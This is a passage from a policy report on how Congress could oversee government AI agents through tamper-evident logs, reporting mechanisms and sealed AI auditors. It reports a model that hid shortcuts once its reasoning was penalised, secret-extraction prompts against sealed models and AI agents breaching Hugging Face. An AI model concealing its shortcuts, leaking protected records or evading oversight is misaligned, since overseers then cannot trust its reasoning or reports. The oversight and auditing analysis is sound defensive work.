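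People's trust in computers also carries over to AI. Henderson had seen no evidence that the Post Office's investigators were ever trained to consider that Horizon might be wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and postmasters couldn't get that evidence. Computer Weekly reports that Darren Jones, who chaired the Commons trade committee, asked the justice minister to reconsider the rule after the government declined to change it. Officials may find it even harder to doubt an AI agent that can write a fluent explanation of each decision.

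Much of the important evidence in these cases consisted of documents that people had written for one another, including the Australian legal advice, the papers González Pérez used and Deloitte's report. An official who doubts a scheme may ask a lawyer about it and leave a letter for investigators to find. An agency that gives the same work to AI agents may never ask anyone, which would leave investigators without that record.

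## What should government AI systems record and report?

An AI agent can leave a fuller record of its work than the officials in those scandals did, but only if its agency decides in advance what to keep. Developers usually store what they need to fix faults, but an investigator may need more to find out, years later, why a family lost its benefits.

### What belongs in the log

Suppose an AI agent handles disability claims and refuses one. To reconstruct that refusal, an investigator would need a log containing:

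- the instructions for this claim, and the standing instructions that the agency gives the agent before every claim
- the name of the official responsible for the agent's work
- the exact version of the AI model
- every file the agent read, as it stood at the time
- every tool call, meaning each time the agent used other software, for example to search a database or send a letter
- everything the agent wrote, including drafts it discarded
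- any human approval, with the approver's name and how long they had the file open.

The standing instructions are easy to overlook. If an official adds a line telling the agent to treat missing paperwork as a sign of fraud, that line could cause thousands of refusals without appearing in any claimant's file. The time officials spend on approvals matters because an official who approves 300 refusals in an hour isn't reviewing them.

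The model version matters because vendors replace models often, and a new version might reject a claim that the previous one would have approved. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* suggests an independent registry that would hold a digital fingerprint of each approved model, which anyone could compare with the model an agency was running.

In September 2025, Representative John Larson and 18 other Democrats introduced a resolution of inquiry requesting "audit trails and audit logs" of DOGE's use of Social Security data, according to *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation*. At the time, the House majority had suspended the rule that lets members force a vote on such resolutions.

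### How to make tampering visible

Officials who control a log can edit it. A hash chain lets other people detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

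The logging program calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function, then F1 = H(entry 1), F2 = H(entry 2, F1) and F3 = H(entry 3, F2).

Suppose a claimant sends 14 medical files, and the agent opens only 12 before recommending a refusal. An official later changes "12" to "14" in the log to hide the mistake. The fingerprints in this example are invented and have four characters; real ones often have 64.

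| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer Lee assigns claim 4471 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Agent opens 12 medical files | 7c09 | 51d3 |
| 3 | Agent recommends refusal, Lee approves | e2b8 | 0f6a |

If the official changes only the text, anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 will get 51d3 and see that the log has 7c09. If the official replaces that fingerprint too, entry 3 no longer matches. But a computer can recalculate all the later fingerprints in moments, which would make the forged log consistent.

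To catch the forgery, someone outside the agency must have a copy of the original final fingerprint, e2b8. For example, the agency could send its latest fingerprint to GAO every hour. GAO would learn almost nothing about the claims, and each fingerprint would cover every earlier entry.

The official could still rewrite anything logged since the last delivery. A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that the program never recorded an action. Agencies can reduce this risk by sending every tool call through a separate logging program, so that the agent can't open a file or send a letter until that program has logged the action. But this doesn't help if officials use a chatbot on their own phones.

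### How long to keep the logs

Many logs of government decisions probably count as federal records already. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of what it did. But agencies apply this definition to their own files, and an agency that treats logs as technical data might delete them within weeks.

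Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and designate them as federal records. An agency could then destroy them only on a schedule approved by the National Archives. White House logs would instead come under the Presidential Records Act.

How long an agency keeps an AI agent's logs should depend on what the agent does. Many agencies already make a similar distinction for email, keeping senior officials' messages permanently and most other employees' for seven years. Seven years would be a reasonable minimum for high-impact AI, because people can bring many kinds of lawsuit against the federal government up to six years after the event. Even that could be too short for a slow investigation. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, and the royal commission into it didn't report until 2023. Agencies could delete an email-sorting agent's logs after a few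 months.

Representative Valerie Foushee's proposed People-First Chatbot Act would generally stop chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than five years and would make them delete logs when a user asks, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). These rules are reasonable for private conversations, but if the bill covered government accounts, an official could ask a vendor to erase evidence.

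Vendor contracts are a more immediate problem. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't keep the agency's requests or the model's answers. Agencies have good reason to want this, since a company that stored years of tax or intelligence data would be an obvious target for hackers. But the company then can't look back for signs of misuse or give a committee the records, so no record exists unless the agency has kept its own log.

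Congress could require any agency that uses zero data retention to store each exchange on its own servers. The agency would then hold the only copy, even when it was under investigation. To guard against tampering, the vendor could keep a fingerprint of each exchange but not the text. The contract would also need to cover anything the vendor doesn't normally give the agency, which may include the model's full written reasoning.

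### Logging and reporting bills in Congress

In 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed standards for AI agents' logs as an amendment to the House's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The amendment is not among the roughly 300 that reached the House floor, as listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and bipartisan support doesn't guarantee a place. For example, the committee blocked a bipartisan plan for an energy security bureau at the State Department (Picon, 2026, *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*).

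Gottheimer tried again in September, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Under the bill, the government's standards agency would write standards for tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Organisations would also keep a continuous inventory of their agents, and the federal cybersecurity agency would help ensure that civilian agencies applied the standards.

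The bill is meant to help organisations find rogue agents in their own networks. It would help Congress indirectly, since a committee can request logs more precisely if all agencies keep the same kind. It too will expire in early January unless it becomes law.

Congress has mostly dealt with military AI through the annual defence policy act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes several reporting requirements in the 2026 act. Under Pentagon policy, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The act now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and explain in unclassified form why it was needed, what weapon it covers and how long it should last.

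This requirement is well designed because a specific decision triggers it and the Pentagon can't classify the whole notice. But the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

Other requirements in the act are weaker. A committee of senior Pentagon officials must report to Congress on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed as of the end of June 2026. The Pentagon must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, so the requirement would not cover a targeting agent used by 20 officers.

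The fiscal 2027 defense policy bill that the House passed in July would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee's draft also required the department to adopt procedures for identifying the commanders who authorise, supervise and end any use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Logs of military AI agents would need to include those commanders' names.

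The House also adopted an amendment from Representative André Carson that would make the department publish unclassified summaries of its half-yearly reports on its policy for these systems. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Carson (2026) also proposed a register of the department's AI systems that would have listed each system's version history, responsible office, intended users and required data. This proposal isn't on the list of amendments that reached the floor.

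The Senate committee's version would have the department build a system for using AI agents throughout its work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the current Congress doesn't finish the bill, the new Democratic majorities can write their own reporting terms.

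### Five ways to inform Congress

Even with good logs, Congress has to know when to ask for them. Lawfare's research agenda and Forethought's policy list both discuss AI systems that would send information to overseers automatically, but neither gives detailed designs.

Periodic reports are the most familiar option. Each quarter, an agency could tell its committees what its AI agents did, how often staff overruled them and what errors it found. But officials would choose what to include, and an agent could make thousands more bad decisions before the next report.

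With live updates, designated committees would hear about important changes as they happened. A new model, a new power to act without approval or a sudden rise in refusals might trigger an update. Committee staff could then ask about a bad formula in its first week. But a live feed from military or intelligence systems would be valuable to foreign spies, and members might start trying to direct operations. Agencies could also use the updates to deflect blame, because a committee that had ignored a warning would find it awkward to complain later.

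Forethought favours software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves surveillance warrants. For example, a report might be triggered when an agent searches a journalist's messages without a warrant on file. The main difficulty is deciding who chooses the triggers. An agency might leave out the conduct it most wanted to hide, while an overly cautious committee might get so many false alarms that its staff stopped reading them.

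Lawfare also discusses whether government AI could comply with congressional subpoenas automatically. The system would find the relevant records and send them to the committee, without months of argument. But somebody would have to check that the subpoena was genuine, and a broad request could release thousands of people's medical files. Presidents would also object to losing the chance to claim privilege. As a compromise, the system could collect and seal the records at once, then release them after a fixed number of days unless officials objected.

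The most ambitious idea is for AI agents to report wrongdoing themselves, rather than have separate software watch them. An agent that decided a request was illegal would send the evidence to Congress or an inspector general. This could replace some of the human whistleblowers that an automated agency would lose.

But an agent working on one part of a task may not know, for example, that a judge has approved the surveillance. The law may also be unclear. Longview Philanthropy asks whether a model should refuse a seemingly valid order that it thinks a court would later declare unlawful, and an agent deciding whether to report the order would face the same problem. Someone could also use forged documents to trick an agent into accusing an innocent official or sending secrets to a fake committee address. If the agent's judgement were faulty, every copy might make the same mistake.

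Sending these reports to an inspector general first would be safer, because the inspector general could check them against facts the agent didn't have. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, so the committee should at least learn how many reports there were and what they concerned.

Automatic flags and live updates look more practical for now than AI whistleblowing, because overseers can agree on the triggers and test them in advance. Whistleblowing depends on the AI agent's legal judgement in situations that nobody anticipated.

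### Is written reasoning good evidence?

Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than people, partly because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a log can store that reasoning. An official who refuses a claim for a bad reason is unlikely to write that reason down.

Written reasoning can mislead, though. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

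This was one training run at one company, so the figures may not apply to other models. But the problem arose by accident, and someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the model was behaving better. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency could cause the same problem by asking a vendor for a model that never writes anything embarrassing. Congress should therefore ask vendors whether they have rewarded or penalised the content of their models' reasoning. The starting figure of 11.2% suggests that reasoning can leave things out even without such a penalty.

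Records of tool calls are better evidence than what the model writes, because a separate program can make them. If the disability agent wrote that it had reviewed all 14 medical files, but the log showed that it opened only 12, an investigator should believe the log.

Investigators can also test an AI system in a way they can't test an official. They can rerun a claim through the same model with only the applicant's nationality changed and see whether the answer changes. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a model's answers can vary. They would also need the original model, so contracts should require vendors to keep old versions available.

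Forethought is right that AI can be easier to audit than people, but mainly because AI leaves detailed records and auditors may be able to rerun its decisions.

### The costs of keeping everything

Officials may stop asking AI candid questions if they think a hostile committee will read them. A lawyer who wants to test a weak argument, or an employee who wonders whether a programme is legal, might use a private chatbot or not ask at all. Investigators would also lose evidence like the written doubts of officials and lawyers that the Robodebt inquiry relied on.

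Emails create the same risk, and agencies still keep them. But the rules could treat what AI agents do differently from what officials discuss with a chatbot. When an agent refuses a claim or searches a database, oversight bodies should be able to get the full log easily. Officials' conversations could have more protection. Longview Philanthropy suggests combining retention rules with judicial controls on who can see the records and limits on how the government may use them.

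Committees could also receive more reports than they can read. The House adopted amendments to its 2027 defence bill that require reports or briefings on the armed forces' use of copper, LED lighting on ships, insect repellent and military campgrounds. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version also has many reporting requirements. Quarterly reports on all 445 high-impact systems in the civilian inventory would add 1,780 documents a year. It would be better for agencies to keep detailed logs that committees can consult when they have questions, and to send reports only when something important happens.

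A complete log could also be used for surveillance. It would contain the medical records, tax files and private messages that agents had read, along with every question employees had asked. A White House looking for disloyal staff could search the log for anyone who had asked how to contact an inspector general, and so identify the people most likely to talk to Congress.

Agencies could reduce the danger by storing each document's digital fingerprint and location instead of another copy. Investigators could still detect changes to the original, as long as the agency kept it. Agency heads could also be required to get permission from a judge or inspector general before searching employees' questions, and the system could record every search. Congress might not need to read most of the logs if software could check them and report only the answer to an agreed question.

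## How could an AI auditor examine secret records without exposing them?

A congressional committee may need the answer to only one question, but somebody usually has to read the files to find it, and the agency can refuse access because they are secret. In 1975 the NSA told the Church Committee that its telegram programme was too sensitive to discuss with anyone but Church and his vice-chairman.

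The executive branch sometimes has good reason to keep records secret. Tax records are private, and a leaked list of suspects would warn the people on it. An inspector who reads thousands of files to answer one question will also learn things unrelated to it, and will remember them even if Congress forbids inspectors to talk.

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines an institution's records for an oversight body and reports what it finds. It could read secret files, give a congressional committee its answer and keep nothing. But both Congress and the executive branch would want proof of which program had read the records, and a firm limit on what it could reveal.

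### Answers instead of files

OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* says that auditors want answers to their questions rather than the data itself. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private information, submitted the comment to a US telecommunications agency. Structured transparency refers to arrangements that let a party learn the answer to an agreed question without receiving the underlying data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) set out the framework and credits the researcher Eric Drexler with the name.

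Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe three problems with handing over records. Whoever receives a copy can pass it on. The copy also reveals more than the recipient needs, just as a driving licence used to prove someone's age in a bar also shows their height and eye colour. And the recipient can't tell whether the sender edited the record first. An outside overseer can address these problems, but would then know more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge.

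Structured transparency is meant to avoid creating such an overseer. A program works on the records while they stay hidden, and nobody can reconstruct them from its answers. The committee can check that the records came from the right source and that the agreed program produced the answer. No single party can change the rules. Bluemke and colleagues think this could let small organisations audit information they aren't allowed to see, and most congressional staff are in the same position.

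### Forethought's modest and ambitious versions

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes two ways for oversight bodies to use AI auditors. In the modest version, a body that already has the right to an agency's records uses AI to go through them faster. The AI flags possible irregularities and rates how serious they are, and staff check the worst ones, so a mistaken flag wastes some time but doesn't accuse anyone in public.

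An inspector general could often start the modest version without a new law. But that version still lets people read everything, so it doesn't help a committee whose request the agency has refused on grounds of secrecy.

In the ambitious version, agencies regularly deposit their records in a sealed store that no human reads in full. AI auditors compare the records with the agencies' press releases, budgets and other public statements, and check whether officials followed the required procedures. The store releases the findings but not the records. Forethought suggests the store could publish summaries in real time.

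Forethought mentions Britain's Post Office scandal as an example of the harm weak oversight can cause. An AI auditor could have compared the Post Office's public statements of confidence in its Horizon software with what its own files contained, including a Deloitte report on remote access.

A sealed store could also ease the problem with contracts that require zero data retention. The company or the agency could encrypt each exchange so that only the store could decrypt it. The record would survive, but neither could browse it. This protects the data less than deletion would, because a thief who broke into the store would find years of it.

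Forethought expects that the ambitious version would need legislation and that agencies would resist it. Forethought also thinks the technical task is much harder when an agency is trying to deceive the auditor.

### Writing the audit plan

Suppose the tax agency uses an AI agent to choose which returns to investigate, and a committee hears that the agent is singling out one party's supporters. The agency doesn't record anyone's party, but many states' voter rolls do. To check the claim, somebody has to match the tax records with the voter rolls.

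Neither the committee nor the agency should hold the matched list. It would give the committee the tax secrets of thousands of voters and show the agency its targets by party, which is what an abusive president would want. An AI auditor could match the lists inside a sealed computer, answer the question and delete the matched list.

An audit plan is the signed specification of an AI auditor's inputs, steps and permitted outputs. For this question it might contain:

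- the inputs: from the agency, the returns that the agent considered, its choices, its standing instructions and its written reasons; from the committee, the voter rolls
- the test: ordinary code compares how often the agent investigated each party's voters within each type of return, and an AI model reads the instructions and reasons for signs of political criteria, such as donations to a campaign
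- the output: YES if the test finds political targeting by an agreed definition, and otherwise NO
- the minimum group size: the code ignores any group with fewer than 1,000 voters from either party.

The comparison has to be within each type of return because overall rates can mislead. In this invented example, the agent considered 200,000 returns and investigated 5,000.

| | Party A voters | Investigated | Party B voters | Investigated |
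|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 80,000 | 800 (1%) | 60,000 | 600 (1%) |
| Cash business | 20,000 | 1,200 (6%) | 40,000 | 2,400 (6%) |
| All returns | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 100,000 | 3,000 (3%) |

Party B's voters were 50% more likely to face an investigation because more of them run cash businesses, which the agent investigates more often. The agent treated wage earners from both parties alike, and business owners too, so the auditor should answer NO.

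If the agent had investigated 720 of Party B's wage earners instead of 600, their investigation rate would have been 1.2%, a fifth higher than Party A's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tries. If the plan defined political targeting as a gap of at least a fifth that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries, the answer would be YES.

The plan also needs to say how much the model must find to count as a positive result. A model that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would raise about five false alarms in 5,000 cases, so a single flag shouldn't be enough. The parties might require 50 flags, or one clear political criterion in the standing instructions. The statistics are stronger evidence than the explanations, because an agent's written reasons can leave out what drove its choice.

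The two sides would probably argue most over which people to compare. The agency might insist on comparing only people who gave to the same charities, on the grounds that some donations predict fraud. But if Party B's supporters favour a particular charity and the agent targets its donors, that comparison would hide the bias the committee is looking for. Hardware can't settle this argument, so the committee needs a statistician's advice before it signs.

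A committee can also keep part of its evidence secret from the agency. If a whistleblower has named ten suspicious cases, the committee could encrypt the list and send it to the auditor with the voter rolls. The agency would know from the plan that the auditor would look at ten cases, but not which ones, which would make it harder to guess who the whistleblower was.

### From signature to answer

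*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI model could act as a trusted go-between for two parties that don't trust each other. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted outputs, YES and NO. The model must retain nothing afterwards, and information may enter and leave only by fixed routes.

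The tax audit could work the same way. The committee and the agency first sign the plan, including the exact code and prompt. They can try it on made-up returns before they commit. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, helps because both sides can test the same model that will read the real records. Shumailov and colleagues say that full checking is impractical, and perhaps impossible, if the model's owner keeps it secret.

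The program then starts in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with this feature, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

The committee still needs to know that the sealed region holds the program it signed. The chip can provide an attestation, which is a hardware-signed statement of exactly which program is running there. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the formula, which in words is:

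attestation = Sign(fingerprint of the program, random number)

Committee staff pick a new random number and send it to the chip. The chip calculates the program's digital fingerprint and signs it together with the number, using a secret key that the hardware protects. Staff check the signature with the matching public key and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they signed. If an official had changed one word of the prompt, the fingerprints would differ. The random number stops the agency from sending an old attestation while it runs a different program.

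Both sides now encrypt their records with the sealed program's public key. Only the program holds the private key that decrypts them, so whoever operates the machine sees scrambled text.

Inside, the model reads the records and ordinary code does any counting. Shumailov and colleagues suggested this combination, and their test of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, supports it. The model was right only 35% of the time when it checked solutions to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, but it did better at writing code to check them. Today's models are far more capable, but code still needs less computing power to count and gives the same answer every time.

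A filter, also written in ordinary code, then releases only YES or NO. Even if someone tricked the model into printing a taxpayer's name, the filter would block it.

If the answer is YES, the agency would have a fixed period to appeal. It could correct an error in its data or propose another question that might explain the gap, such as whether the extra cases all involved the same fraudulent tax preparer. The sealed program would check the appeal under signed rules, so neither side could use the appeal to extract more information. A permanent list of appeals would reveal whether an agency kept adjusting its data until the answer changed.

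An open-source prototype from 2026 runs this whole sequence on commercial hardware. It is only a demonstration, and anyone can sign in as either party and read the other's data.

### What a yes or no can give away

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. An auditor that answers one such question a week therefore releases at most 52 bits a year. Computers usually store a letter of English text in eight bits, so a year of answers could carry six letters, too few to leak a tax return. If the auditor may also answer "not enough data", this third option raises the limit to about 82 bits a year.

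But 52 bits are more than enough to identify someone. Suppose a staff member who can ask any yes-or-no question wants to find a secret informant among a million people. Asking whether the surname begins with a letter from A to K rules out about half of them, and another good question halves the rest. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, people, so at one question a week, the staff member could identify the informant in less than five months.

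A single yes-or-no answer can reveal some secrets, such as whether the agency is investigating a particular senator. Limiting the auditor to one bit of output a week would not protect those secrets.

The plan therefore has to restrict the questions as well as the number of answers. Repeating the targeting test every week is fairly safe, because each answer concerns thousands of people. The minimum group size prevents the committee from defining a group of one business owner to learn whether the agency is investigating that person.

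A minimum group size isn't enough to protect individuals if the auditor releases counts. Suppose a committee asks how many people in a group of 1,001 are under investigation, and the answer is 31. It then removes one person from the group and asks again. If the answer is 30, the committee knows that the person it removed is under investigation, even though both groups had at least 1,000 members.

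Differential privacy protects against this by adding a small random amount to each count, so the result would look almost the same with or without any one person. Bluemke and colleagues explain that the method strictly limits how likely anyone is to trace a result back to an individual. The protection weakens as the auditor answers more questions about the same people, so the plan must also cap the number of questions.

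Even the time a model takes to answer can reveal information, because long answers take longer to write than short ones. Duddu and He made their models produce the same amount of text every time and discarded the padding afterwards.

### When the committee wants an explanation

A committee that receives a YES learns that something is wrong, but not what. A short written explanation would be more useful but much harder to keep free of secrets.

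Duddu and He ran three small open-weight models in a trusted execution environment and asked them questions about documents containing names, places and other private details. The sealed hardware kept outsiders from reading the documents directly, but it couldn't stop the models from repeating their contents. When the questions were designed to extract the secrets, two of the models revealed them every time and the third did so in 57% of its answers.

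The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another AI model check every answer and rewrite any that contained a secret. With both defences, at most 3% of answers to the hostile questions revealed a secret, counting paraphrases. Questions that asked a model to describe or spell out a secret still worked up to 5% of the time. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers counted only details that a detection program had marked as private beforehand.

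Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible. That may be fair for ordinary business data, but with a 5% leak rate, a persistent questioner could expect one leak in every 20 attempts. For the names of informants, a committee should accept only YES or NO answers and have a cleared inspector general investigate any YES. Written explanations are better suited to less dangerous questions, such as why an agent refuses so many disability claims.

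With the defences in place, the models scored less than six percentage points lower on general tests and mostly answered the questions about the documents nearly as well as before. They took two to three seconds to answer. Checking an answer added nearly nine seconds, and rewriting it added about 29 more. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

Large collections of records are a bigger problem. If the auditor opened only the relevant files, whoever ran the machine could see which ones and guess what the committee was looking for, so Duddu and He had the model read every file for every question. They consider this impractical beyond 100,000 records. In the tax example, at two seconds a file, reading the reasons for the 5,000 investigations would take under three hours on one of their machines. Reading all 200,000 returns would take more than four days, which is another reason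 to let code do the comparison.

### Could cryptography replace the sealed chip?

An auditor in a trusted execution environment is only as trustworthy as the chip it runs on. The parties must trust that the manufacturer made the chip properly and that nobody can spy on it from outside, for example by timing its computations. Two older methods rely on mathematics instead.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about the information.

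Before language models could read files, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed a system that used both methods to oversee secret surveillance orders. American judges can order technology companies to hand over users' data, and they often seal the orders so that suspects don't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forgot to unseal many of them and that Congress couldn't tell how much surveillance was going on. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies.

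Under the design, a judge who signs an order also publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment reveals nothing about the order, but the judge can open it later and prove that nobody has changed the contents. When an agency asks a company for data, it publishes its own commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can check the proofs without learning whom the agency is watching.

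In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. With Frankle and colleagues' system, the forged orders would have had no matching commitment from a judge, which could have exposed the forgery.

The system also counts the orders signed by all judges without revealing how many each one signed. Suppose a judge has signed nine orders. She could split the nine into 412, −731 and 328 and send each number to a different appeals court. Each number looks random, but together they add up to nine. Every judge does the same, each court adds up the numbers it has received, and the courts combine their totals. The real design uses twelve courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one court is honest.

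In a simulation with random data, the courts' part of this calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, roughly the size of the federal judiciary. Without the appeals courts as intermediaries, adding up figures from just 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. Harder questions, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, could take tens of minutes. These speeds would be fast enough for a report once or twice a year.

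Frankle and colleagues say that no technology can force people to record what they really did. If an agency and a company both kept quiet, the public record would show nothing. The researchers rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when prosecutors bring the data to court. This check wouldn't work for intelligence agencies, whose surveillance may never lead to a trial.

These methods could handle part of the tax audit. The committee and the agency could use multi-party computation to match their lists and compare the rates without having to trust a chip. The agency could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that every investigation met a written rule, if the rule was precise enough to express as a calculation.

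But neither method is practical for reading the agent's 5,000 written reasons. Duddu and He cite a system that ran a small language model under multi-party computation and took about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, even one-word verdicts on 5,000 cases would take more than 17 days. Running a model in a trusted execution environment adds less than 7% to the normal time.

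| | What it can check | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Anything that code or an AI model can work out from the records | Less than 7% extra time | The chip, its maker and the model's judgement |
| Secure multi-party computation | Totals, matches and simple comparisons | Seconds for a total, but minutes per word for a language model | That the parties doing the calculation don't all conspire |
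| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a hidden record meets a precise rule | Rises with the complexity of the rule | That whoever set up the system didn't keep a way to forge proofs |

With all three, the parties also have to trust that the agency supplied genuine and complete records.

The last entry in the table matters because some zero-knowledge systems start from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that respected court institutions generate the numbers jointly, ideally with institutions from other branches of government. Congress should insist on taking part if the system will be used to oversee the president.

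The choice also depends on how much harm a broken chip could do. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their approach gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because nobody can prove mathematically that a model will interpret a question correctly. For tax records, the weaker guarantee is probably acceptable in exchange for an auditor that can read. For a list of spies, an intelligence agency could reasonably insist on a narrower cryptographic check, or on keeping the machine in its own building with committee staff present.

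### Trials so far

OpenMined has tried out structured transparency with companies and governments. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of OpenMined's projects.

In 2023 OpenMined worked with the French video site Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups. Outside researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data, which they used to write their code. The company read the code, approved it and let it run on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

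This was cheap and avoided long legal negotiations, but the researchers had to trust Dailymotion to supply complete data. OpenMined has proposed later versions that would stop a company from deleting awkward records before an audit.

The other project involved the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that safety tests often require evaluators and developers to exchange sensitive information. In this case, the institute wanted to test a model with biology questions that Anthropic couldn't see, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. They put the questions and the model into a trusted execution environment, which issued certificates proving that it had run only code that both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours.

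The trial run used a public model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and public biology questions, so no secrets were at risk. Beers and Toner thought that using the method on the largest models would take much more engineering but no new basic research.

Google DeepMind (2026) went further in an August 2026 trial, letting outsiders test one of its commercial Gemini Flash Lite models with confidential questions. Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the evaluation groups AVERI and MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither their questions nor the model's answers. The test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on the sealed hardware to keep Google out. A committee that audited an agency on the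 agency's computers would depend on such hardware in the same way.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on private ways to test AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. In its 2026 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy listed privacy-preserving auditing systems among the ways to oversee government AI that it wanted to fund.

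In these trials, outsiders examined a company's product with the company's consent, but a government agency audited by a legislature might have something to hide. Beers and Toner stress that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the system's owner could veto any question. An agency with the same veto would approve a question about average processing times and reject the one about political targeting. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research, and cite a bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet researchers' projects and social media companies would have to give the researchers data. Congress could similarly name someone outside the agency to approve an audit plan when the agency won't sign.

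Developers can test whether AI auditors work before such a law passes. Forethought suggests using internal documents from old cases that have since become public, such as the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The auditor would see only what the company knew at the time, and researchers could check how much of the fraud it found.

Forethought also proposes a pilot with an inspector general. Agencies that refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act often claim that releasing a document would harm national security or someone's privacy. An AI auditor could read the withheld documents and assess whether each claim was justified. The inspector general already has the right to see these documents, and they would never have to leave the office's secure system.

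## How could an AI auditor fail or be misused?

In Forethought's proposed pilot, staff could catch the AI auditor's mistakes because an inspector general can already read every document. A sealed auditor would be harder to correct because nobody who receives its answers can see the files behind them.

### Records the auditor never sees

Missing records are the most serious problem because they can defeat every other safeguard. An attestation proves which program ran, and a fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed a deposited file, but neither can reveal a file that the agency left out. If the tax agency ran a second AI agent, which does choose returns by party, on a computer the committee doesn't know about, the auditor would read the first agent's records and correctly answer NO.

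Agencies can leave things out without meaning to deceive anyone, as NASA did when it omitted research projects from its earlier AI inventories.

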